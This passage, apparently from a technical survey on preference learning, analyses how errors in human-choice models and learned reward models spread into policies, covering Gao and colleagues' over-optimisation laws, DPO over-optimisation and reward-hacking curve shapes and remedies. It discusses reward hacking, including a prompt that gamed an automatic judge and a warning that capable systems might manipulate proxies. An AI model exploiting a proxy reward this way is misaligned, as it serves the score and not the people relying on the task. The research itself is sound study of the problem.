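The logarithm also appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. RePO adds D, so a promising step counts for less if the writer was likely to continue badly. The paper proves that this regret is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping terms of the kind Ng, Harada and Russell described, so the offsets that could bias a summed reward do not affect it.

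The table gives results for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and the last two rows show win rates judged by a language model. KTO is another method without a separate reward model. It learns from labels that mark single responses as good or bad and does not use regret.

| Test | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.7B | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
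| GSM8K, 4B | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH, 1.7B | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH, 4B | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, 4B | 32.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 |
| Arena-Hard, 4B | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |

RePO beats DPO in every row, but KTO makes similar gains without using regret and wins three of the six. The mathematics comparison is also biased towards RePO, because the researchers tuned the training settings only for their own method and gave it a learning rate ten times that of the others. The labels came from GPT-5-mini or from checking final answers, so the results don't show whether people choose by regret.

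A further experiment tests whether RePO already treats unfinished work as worse than finished work. The researchers cut the last 16 to 80 tokens (word pieces) from correct solutions and added about 30,000 pairs that marked the cut version as worse. With the smaller model, DPO's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO's stayed near 80%. They conclude that RePO has this preference built in and DPO has to learn it from data. However, in their main results DPO scored 77.3% on the same test without the extra pairs. Measured against that score, the pairs would have added only 0.4 percentage points.

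## How far a small error in the preference model or the reward can spread

Partial return and regret are very different rules, so confusing them can ruin a policy. But even a nearly correct preference model leaves some error, which can grow both when a program turns people's choices into a reward and when training turns that reward into a policy.

Most of the theory about the first point concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of a task instead of comparisons. Its counterpart to the preference model is the behavioural model, a rule that gives the probability of each action for someone with a given reward. The best-known one is Boltzmann rationality:

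P(action) ∝ e^(β · value of the action),

where the value is the expected return from taking the action and then behaving optimally, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With only two options, this is the logistic rule again.

### A demonstrator built to mislead

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a tiny error in the behavioural model can cause a large error in the learned reward. They measure the model error by the KL divergence between the true and assumed action probabilities, and the reward error by the squared distance between the true and learned reward parameters. For any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward, but for whom the reward error is more than half the largest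 possible.

In the simplest example, the only decision is to choose a number a between 0 and 1, and the reward is a^θ · (1 − a)^(1 − θ). Someone with θ near 0 wants low numbers, and someone with θ near 1 wants high ones.

1. The program assumes Boltzmann rationality.
2. The demonstrator follows that rule too, with one exception. If θ is below 0.001, numbers in a minute interval near the top of the range get a billion times their normal weight.
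3. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the demonstrator still lands in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the KL divergence is only about 0.01.
4. The dataset consists of one choice, and it lies in that interval. The program infers a θ near 1, although the true value is near 0.

Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial because the bias is placed exactly at the recorded actions. They require each recorded action to be the demonstrator's most likely one, but this means little when actions are continuous. Almost any other dataset from the same person would have led to the right inference. The construction also does not carry over directly to comparisons, because a comparison has only two answers, and a rule that is nearly right about every pair cannot be badly wrong about the probability of either answer.

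### When the error stays proportionate

Their positive result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. As the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, by at least some constant c. Then

expected squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) · KL divergence,

where the divergence is now an average over the states that the demonstrator visits, at the true reward. With unlimited data the reasoning is short, and it needs the condition only for the assumed model:

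1. The learned parameters fit the data at least as well as the true ones do, under the assumed model.
2. Because of the curvature, the difference in average loss between the two is at least c/2 times their squared distance.
3. That difference cannot exceed the KL divergence, since no model fits the demonstrator's choices better than the demonstrator's own probabilities do.

The condition rules out actions that become less likely and then more likely again as a reward grows. It can fail, even though it seems reasonable that raising the reward for chocolate should not make anyone switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is optimal if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between, so someone who sees the agent go up cannot tell which range applies.

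They also bound the KL divergence for two common human biases, a false belief about how actions work and an excessive preference for early rewards. The second bound is

KL divergence ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and the actual discount factors. It shows that the error shrinks with the bias, but the numbers are too large to be useful. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500. A model that assumed random choice among the five actions would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

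The experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. In three small gridworlds, simulated demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip or cared too much about early rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, simulated players misjudged the lander's engines or had not finished learning to fly. The reward error grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards that policy, the reward error fell. However, each experiment involved inferring only one number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad, so there were few ways for the inference to go wrong.

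Larger errors in the preference model cause larger errors in the reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares programs that correctly model a simulated person's bias with programs that always assume Boltzmann rationality, on random tasks and a driving task. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference far more than any difference between the biases did. In one gridworld, for example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward without seeing a better one further away, and a program that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

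### One careless answer in a hundred

A preference model can also be sensitive without any adversarial construction. Suppose people choose by partial return, but give a random answer 1% of the time, and the program assumes the plain logistic rule. The assumed probabilities are then wrong by at most half a percentage point. People compare each outcome of a gamble with a safe outcome worth 0, and the program gets unlimited answers:

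| | True reward | Share who pick the better outcome | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win (60% chance) | 6 | 99.26% | 4.9 |
| Lose (40% chance) | −10 | 99.50% | −5.3 |
| Average of the gamble | −0.4 | | 0.8 |

The true average is negative, so the agent should play safe, but a policy trained on the learned reward will gamble. The logistic curve is almost flat at such large differences, so a very small change in the share of answers corresponds to a large change in reward. Here c is about 0.000045. The KL divergence for the losing outcome is only 0.019, but the bound multiplies it by 44,000 and so allows a squared error of about 830, compared with an actual squared error of 22. A reward error that is proportionate to the error in the preference model can therefore still be very large. If the developer knows about the random answers, the error is easy to correct, and Christiano and colleagues'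 allowance for such answers does this.

### What inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask exactly which errors in a behavioural model are harmless, assuming unlimited data. They judge harmlessness by two standards. The weaker requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

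| Assumed behavioural model | Harmless by the weaker standard | Harmless by the stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Nothing | Nothing |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any demonstrator who takes the optimal actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy (values randomness as well as reward) | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann model is the most robust of the three. Under the weaker standard, it only has to be right about which actions people take most often, much as the identifiability of regret depends only on the order of the segments. None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about the effects of actions.

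By these standards, two rewards either match or they don't, so a trivial discrepancy counts as much as a serious one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated. If a policy is optimised for one reward, its shortfall on the other is at most a constant times this distance.

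Even with this finer measure, they find almost no tolerance. If the assumed discount factor differs from the true one at all, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible. Their example has a direct route to a goal and a detour through one extra state. Suppose the program assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and the demonstrator's is 0.98. Add 990 to the reward for entering the extra state and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it:

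- at 0.99, the value of the detour changes by 990 − 0.99 · 1,000 = 0
- at 0.98, it changes by 990 − 0.98 · 1,000 = 10.

The program cannot distinguish the original reward from the altered one, because both lead to the same behaviour under its assumptions. But if the detour was worse by 5 under the demonstrator's discount factor, the altered reward makes it better by 5. A smaller difference between the discount factors has the same effect if the added numbers are larger.

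They also prove that no behavioural model that varies continuously with the reward is robust to small changes in the observed policy. Two people with opposite but very weak preferences both act almost at random, so their policies are nearly identical even though their rewards are at distance 1. Excluding small rewards does not help, because a reward can contain large values that cancel out over time, like the 990 and the 1,000, and still express only a weak preference.

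This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, whose bound allows for a slightly wrong discount factor. The two results differ in which rewards the program may consider. Skalse and Abate generally allow every possible reward, including absurd ones with large cancelling terms. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which rules out pairs of rewards that the data cannot tell apart. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. They also object that the squared distance between rewards is a poor measure, since doubling a reward changes the distance without changing any policy. They accept that restricting the candidate rewards could avoid some of their negative results. If no reward can exceed 10, for instance, the trick above shifts the value of the detour by at most about 0.1 or 0.2. But the restriction is safe only if it doesn't exclude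 the true reward.

Learning the behavioural model from data does not remove the difficulty. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that learning the reward and the behavioural model together from one stream of data, with a preference for the simplest combination, always leaves degenerate solutions available.

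### From reward error to policy shortfall

Suppose the reward model has a low error on held-out data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025), Fluri, Lang and colleagues ask what this implies for the policy.

Let D be the distribution of states and actions in the data, R the true reward and R̂ the learned one. J(π) is the expected true return of a policy π. Then

error = average of |R̂ − R| over D, divided by the range of R

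shortfall(π) = (J(best policy) − J(π)) / (J(best policy) − J(worst policy)).

They prove two things about a policy π̂ that is optimal for the learned reward:

1. If D(s, a) > 0 for every state s and action a, then for every L > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that error ≤ ε implies shortfall(π̂) < L.
2. For every ε > 0, if some policy has a shortfall of at least L, and D gives a total probability below ε to the states and actions it visits, then there is a learned reward with error ≤ ε for which that policy is optimal.

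Both statements can be true because the required accuracy depends on the data distribution. The first is about the accuracy needed for a given distribution, while the second is about an accuracy chosen in advance, which will be insufficient for some distributions.

The first statement follows from a short calculation. If the average error is small, the error on any one action can be at most the average divided by that action's probability in the data. The loss of return is therefore at most

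ε · (range of R) / ((1 − γ) · smallest probability in D),

where γ is the discount factor. The second statement has an even simpler proof. Take the true reward and raise it to its maximum wherever the bad policy goes. The data hardly cover those places, so the average error stays below ε, but the bad policy now gets the maximum reward at every step and no policy can beat it.

More varied data do not always help. If there are more than 1/ε bad policies, no two of which share a state-action pair, the data cannot cover them all well, because the pairs visited by at least one policy must have a total probability below ε in the data. Language allows a very large number of different bad responses.

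*Pointwise or Pairwise* gives a related limit that no learning method can avoid. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every learner there is some true reward that forces a shortfall of the order of

√(C · ε) + R_max · √(C · log|F| / N),

with a probability that does not go to zero. Here C grows as the data cover the relevant behaviour less well, ε is the error that remains because none of the candidate rewards is exactly right, |F| is the number of candidates, R_max is the largest reward and N is the number of samples. More samples shrink only the second term. If coverage gets worse by a factor of 100, both terms grow tenfold.

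### A harmful answer in 0.1% of the data

Suppose a chatbot can give either a good answer to a prompt, with a true reward of 1, or a harmful one, with a true reward of 0. Harmful answers make up 0.1% of the data. The reward model scores the good answer correctly but gives the harmful one 1.2. Its average error on the data is only 0.001 · 1.2 = 0.0012. But a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the harmful answer, so its true reward is 0, which is 100% below the best possible.

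Held-out comparisons would hardly reveal the fault. If each pair consists of two random answers from the data, only 0.2% of pairs contain one answer of each kind, and the wrong score raises the average loss by about 0.0003. A developer relying on average error alone would need it to be below 0.001 to rule out this failure, or below 0.000001 if the harmful answer made up only one in a million answers.

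Fluri and colleagues prove that a KL penalty does not remove the problem. The example shows why. With a penalty of strength λ, and a starting policy that produced the data, the best policy has

odds of the harmful answer = (0.001 / 0.999) · e^((score of harmful − score of good) / λ).

With λ = 0.1 and the score of 1.2, the policy gives the harmful answer 0.7% of the time, so the penalty works. If the reward model scores the harmful answer at 2 instead, the policy gives it 96% of the time, though the average error is still only 0.002. The average error needed to make the harmful answer as likely as the good one rises from 0.001 without the penalty to 0.0017 with it. For the one-in-a-million answer, it rises from 0.000001 to 0.0000024. As the harmful answer becomes rarer, the penalty's protection grows only logarithmically, while the answer's weight in the average error shrinks in proportion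 to its probability.

Best-of-N selection is safer here because it multiplies the probability of any answer by at most N. With 16 samples, the probability of the harmful answer rises from 0.1% to at most 1.6%, however high its score.

These theorems show that a reward model can have a low test error and still be bad, but not how often training would produce such a model. A network's score for a rare answer depends partly on similar answers in the data, which may keep the score reasonable. Optimisation makes failure more likely, because it needs to find only one answer that the reward model overrates. Even so, the damage need not be immediate, since the true reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments rose before it fell.

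### Wrong noise settings in MAVRL

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about average cases. Its method learns one reward from four types of simulated feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stop signals. Each type has its own rule for how the reward produces the feedback.

When every rule was correct, a more accurate reward did not always give a better policy. Baur and colleagues measured the accuracy of the learned rewards with EPIC, a distance that ignores differences in scale and shaping. They scored returns on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is near-optimal. On one gridworld, the combination of feedback types with the smallest distance from the true reward (0.380) led to a return of 82, while the combination with the largest distance (0.520) led to 94. This evidence is weak because each return is an average of only ten runs. Skalse and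 Abate also show that EPIC does not bound the shortfall in the way their own distance does.

Baur and colleagues then made the feedback much less reliable than the program assumed. For comparisons, the program assumed β = 5, but the labels were generated with β = 0.01. A segment that is better by 1 per step would be chosen 99.3% of the time at β = 5, but only 50.25% of the time at β = 0.01. For demonstrations, the assumed β was 10 and the true β was 0.1. They also added noise to the ratings and made the simulated supervisor far less ready to stop the agent than the program assumed. The table shows the return with correct and with wrong settings on three gridworlds.

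| Corrupted feedback | Used alone: cliff | Sparse | Trap | With the other types: cliff | Sparse | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 → 47 | 80 → 20 | 78 → 43 | 100 → 90 | 100 → 90 | 95 → 92 |
| Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 95 → 10 | 47 → 43 | 100 → 38 | 100 → 50 | 95 → 73 |
| Ratings | 41 → 30 | 59 → 30 | 60 → 36 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 95 → 100 |
| Stops | 84 → 29 | 90 → 20 | 46 → 46 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 90 | 95 → 100 |
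| All four | | | | 100 → 43 | 100 → 50 | 95 → 54 |

The drop from 80 to 20 with comparisons may come entirely from the lack of information in the labels and not from the wrong β, so it does not necessarily contradict the theory that a wrong β should be harmless. With unlimited labels, the program would learn the true reward divided by 500, which has the same optimal policies. But it had only 64 labels, and they were almost coin flips. It would take about 40,000 answers about a single pair for the slight lean towards the better segment to equal one standard error. A program that knew the true β could not have learned much from 64 such labels either, but Baur and colleagues do not report results for one.

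The demonstrations give clearer evidence that the assumption itself did harm. The program had one demonstration per gridworld, which was close to a random walk, and treated it as an expert's. Even when the program also had three sound types of feedback, the return was only 38 on the cliff map and 50 on the sparse one. On the same maps, every pair of uncorrupted feedback types reached at least 70, including the pairs without demonstrations. Leaving the demonstration out would probably have been better than trusting it, although with ten runs the standard errors are 13 and 17 points.

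## Over-optimisation measured against a known true reward

Worst-case bounds do not show how, or how soon, a typical run goes wrong. Finding out requires measuring the true reward at every stage of optimisation, which would take a very large number of human labels. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model instead of human labellers, and later studies of over-optimisation still use their method.

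### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues treated its score as the true reward by definition and called it the gold reward. They then followed the usual steps of RLHF:

1. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both responses, and the label always favoured the higher score. The researchers made 100,000 labels and kept 10% of them for testing.
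3. They fitted proxy reward models to the labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded the gold score along the way. The gold score had no influence on the optimisation.

For the last step they used both best-of-N selection, with up to 60,000 responses per prompt, and PPO without a KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

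The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that best-of-N selected using a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| N | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling paragraph about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
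| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Scores for a single prompt fluctuate like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many prompts. The gold model also rates the pothole slightly above the sponge, so it is a poor judge of riddles. That does not affect the experiment, which only measures how well a policy scores under the gold model.

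### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. For best-of-N, the usual formula for the divergence follows from a short calculation. Rank all possible responses to a prompt by proxy score, and let u be a response's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single random response is equally likely to have any u. The best of N has probability density N · u^(N−1), and the average of log u is then −1/N. If there are no ties,

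KL divergence = average of log(N · u^(N−1)) = log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The divergence therefore grows very slowly with N. Even 60,000 responses per prompt only bring it to 10.

The two fitted laws are

best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d).

The coefficient a describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and b how fast the improvement wears off. Both depend on the proxy and on the optimisation method. The gold score peaks where its slope is 0. The slope is a − 2b · d for best-of-N and a − b − b · log d for reinforcement learning, and setting each to 0 gives the peak positions in the table. Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients without listing the values, so the worked examples use round numbers.

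| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | a / 2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a² / 4b | b · e^(a/b − 1) |
| Back to the starting score at d = | a / b | e^(a/b) |
| Example | a = 1, b = 0.25 | a = 1, b = 0.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 | 7.4 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1 | 1.36 |
| KL divergence when the gain is gone | 16 | 55 |

(A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the height of the best-of-N peak, but that is its position.)

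In the best-of-N example, the gold score peaks at about 150 responses per prompt. It falls to 0.66 at 60,000 responses, and the whole gain would be lost at about 24 million, so it takes a lot of computation for best-of-N to do worse than no selection. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. In these experiments, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

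The best-of-N law has the stronger support. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a later experiment up to N = 60,000 well. They found the reinforcement learning law by trying several forms. It can't be right near the initial policy, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives with a finite slope extrapolated worse. Neither law comes from a theory of how reward models fail.

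### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough with size that Gao and colleagues could predict a proxy's peak gold score from its number of parameters. Under reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for all sizes and b shrank as size increased. The position of the peak depends exponentially on a/b, so a small change in b can move it far. In the example, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the peak gold score from 1.36 to 1.79. More comparisons also helped, but the effect was less regular.

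Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold score. This is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's faults sooner. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, both tiny by current standards, and they warn that their laws may not hold for systems capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

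A KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given divergence, but not the gold score. Its only effect on the gold score was to make it level off earlier in training, so stopping the run early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to improve the gold score, and also to reduce it. When gold scores were compared against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked similar, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

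### Labels that come from a scalar reward

In these experiments, every label came from a single reward function, as the preference model assumes. The labels reflected no false beliefs about the task, and the gold model applied the same standard to every pair. Over-optimisation still occurred, so it can occur even when people choose in the ways the developer expects.

The assumed Bradley-Terry rule still did not exactly match how the labels were produced, because it predicts some mistakes and the gold model's labels contained none. As in the noiseless gridworld experiments, the labels showed which response was better but not by how much. Gao and colleagues later corrected the overall scale of the proxy scores, which does not change which response best-of-N selects.

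This mismatch cannot explain the fall by itself. With unlimited noiseless labels and a flexible enough network, a proxy would rank the responses to each prompt exactly as the gold model does. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so more samples could never lower the gold score. Weakening a KL penalty could not lower the ideal policy's gold score either, because that score changes in proportion to the covariance between gold and proxy scores among the policy's own responses, and the covariance is never negative when both scores rank responses in the same order. The gold score can fall only if the proxy ranks some responses wrongly, and here those errors came from limited data, limited networks or imperfect training. The noiseless labels may have affected which errors the networks made.

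Gao and colleagues also drew labels at random from the gold model's probabilities, but report only that the results were noisier. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*) ran a larger version of the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They drew some of their labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which made the rule exactly correct, and about a third of those labels favoured the response with the lower gold score. The best gold score a policy could reach still depended on the number of comparisons, so a correct rule did not make up for a lack of data.

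Gao and colleagues suggest that the proxy has two kinds of error. Random noise, as in their minimal example, slows the rise in true reward and so lowers a. They attribute the fall, and so most of b, to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. This would explain why b shrinks as proxies get larger and more robust, but they did not test the two kinds of error separately.

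The set-up also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. If human raters choose responses that only look good, or choose by a different rule from the one the developer assumes, that error adds to the one Gao and colleagues measured.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they do have an implicit reward for each response:

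implicit reward = λ · log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model),

where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. Training raises the implicit reward of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of λ. In place of a gold reward, they used the share of the models' summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the ones in the dataset.

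With all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, and IPO was the least affected method. With weak KL penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse. The decline began before they had seen any comparison twice, so repeated data did not cause it. Penalising long summaries did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

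Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Their best-of-N law, which is quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law, so the data do not support one law over the other.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which does not determine how much probability a policy gives to responses outside the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the starting model, and the dataset contains one label for A over B and one for B over A. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so a policy that gives each of them 50% has the same loss as one that gives each of them 0.5% and the remaining 99% to C, which appears in neither comparison. In a small simulation with a single labelled pair, all three methods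 moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

The language-model results are harder to interpret than those of the gold-reward experiment. People labelled the comparisons but GPT-4 judged the summaries, so some of the fall may reflect disagreement between people and GPT-4 rather than over-optimisation.

### Proxies that produce other curves

Optimising a wrong proxy does not inevitably make the true reward rise and then fall, although Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe reward hacking as "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so optimisation does no harm.

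Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score lies between percentiles x and y, written as fractions, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then selects a good answer with probability y^N − x^N. The table gives this probability as a percentage for five imperfect proxies.

| Percentiles of the good answers | N = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40 and 60–100 | 50 | 71 | 89 | 98 | 100 | 100 | Rise |
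| 50–95 | 45 | 65 | 75 | 66 | 44 | 4 | Rise, then fall |
| 0–50 | 50 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fall |
| 0–50 and 95–100 | 55 | 35 | 25 | 34 | 56 | 96 | Fall, then rise |
| 50–60 and 99–100 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 15 | 47 | Rise, fall, rise |

Where the proxy's errors fall matters more than how many there are. Suppose the good answers lie between the 50th and 95th percentiles of proxy score. The proxy is then positively correlated with quality overall and is a useful guide for small N, but the top 5% of scores all belong to bad answers, so a large N selects almost only bad answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives a similar example from 2026 in which the proxy looks informative at first, but strong optimisation favours a bad answer that started with a probability of 2%.

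*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes the first four shapes and states a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the best-of-N curve can change direction at most once. The last line of the table is a counterexample, since the probability peaks at N = 2, falls to a low at N = 7 and then rises again. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with N. The theorem holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Without that condition, a developer who sees the true reward fall cannot rule out a later recovery.

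Gold-score curves from real systems also differ in shape. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions with a rubric (a list of marking criteria) showed the classic pattern. Its gold score on an unfamiliar test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning seems to have deteriorated almost from the start. Its accuracy on 84 test questions was 50% at step 15 and 33% at step 45, when the KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a policy can evidently get worse without moving far. Wahi reports a flat curve from a production system. A prompt change raised an automatic judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge rewarded, but the system became no more precise at its actual task of identifying defects.

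Very large errors are a separate danger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors, where extreme values are very rare, from heavy-tailed ones, where they are more common. With light tails, weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach any level of true reward. With heavy tails, some policies reach any level of proxy reward while earning no more true reward than the starting policy. The reward models they examined appeared to have light tails. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that the true reward's tail also matters. If it is heavier than the error's tail, optimisation remains useful. As the error's tail becomes relatively heavier, optimisation becomes first useless and then harmful. But light tails give no protection if the errors depend on the response. Even if all the proxy scores in the table lay between 0 and 1, the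 good answers at percentiles 50 to 95 would still disappear.

Some errors even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. In the simplest version of their model, training pushes each response up or down by its probability times the difference between its score and the current average. Suppose a policy gives a bad answer (true reward 0) 90% of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 9% of the time and the best one (1) 1% of the time:

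| | Push on the mediocre answer | Push on the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 0.09 · (0.5 − 0.055) = 0.040 | 0.01 · (1 − 0.055) = 0.009 |
| Mediocre answer wrongly scored 0 | 0.09 · (0 − 0.01) = −0.001 | 0.01 · (1 − 0.01) = 0.010 |

With correct scores, the policy shifts toward the mediocre answer four times as fast as toward the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stay stuck near such an answer for an arbitrarily long time, which the wrong score prevents. They also prove that errors on sufficiently rare responses barely affect training of a fixed length, though the longer the training, the rarer the responses have to be. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a harmful answer that made up 0.1% of the data took over the policy, because that example concerned the final optimum.

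### What the remedies recover

If the true reward peaks, optimisation can be stopped at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of responses with known true rewards to choose the best N. It can also tune soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N responses at random, favouring those with higher proxy scores. HedgeTune chooses the setting at which proxy and true reward are no longer correlated among the responses being selected.

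Khalaf and colleagues tested tuned soft selection on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy that was correct except in the top 5% of scores, where it conflicted with the true reward. From about N = 50 onwards, the method achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. In a second test, they fitted proxies with 44 million parameters to up to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, in some runs with 25% label noise. When the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation increased, soft selection reached the peak and avoided the decline. When a proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best setting was to ignore the proxy. Tuning therefore prevents the loss of true reward from over-optimisation, but it does not make the proxy more accurate, and it requires true rewards from people or a stronger model.

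Another approach lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses by subtracting an estimate of how uncertain the reward model is about each one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which takes this approach, shows that under several reward models, accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K rises and then falls as N grows. The penalty targets the errors that Gao and colleagues blame for the fall, but it offers less protection when the reward model is confident and wrong about familiar kinds of response.

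Fresh comparisons attack the same errors at their source. Gao and colleagues use their law to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels and refitting the proxy k times during training. If each round covers a distance of d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the total is

gold score = k · (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)) = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k).

In the reinforcement learning example, four rounds would raise the gold score at d = 2.7 from 1.36 to about 3.2. The calculation assumes that distances add up from round to round, and it must fail for large k because the predicted gain grows without limit. Gao and colleagues did not test it. Even if the calculation were right, new rounds would leave the coefficient a unchanged, so the loss from random noise would remain.

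Ensembles combine several scores so that their errors might cancel out. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation, one of them subtitled "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines scores from several models, using weights tuned on 200 examples with known answers. One of the scores is the probability of each response under the model that writes the responses, so the method can fall back on that model when a reward model is unreliable. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over sample sizes from 20 to 200, where the scores were the probabilities that four small language models gave to each answer.

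| Model writing the answers | No selection | Strongest best-of-N baseline | Tuned ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
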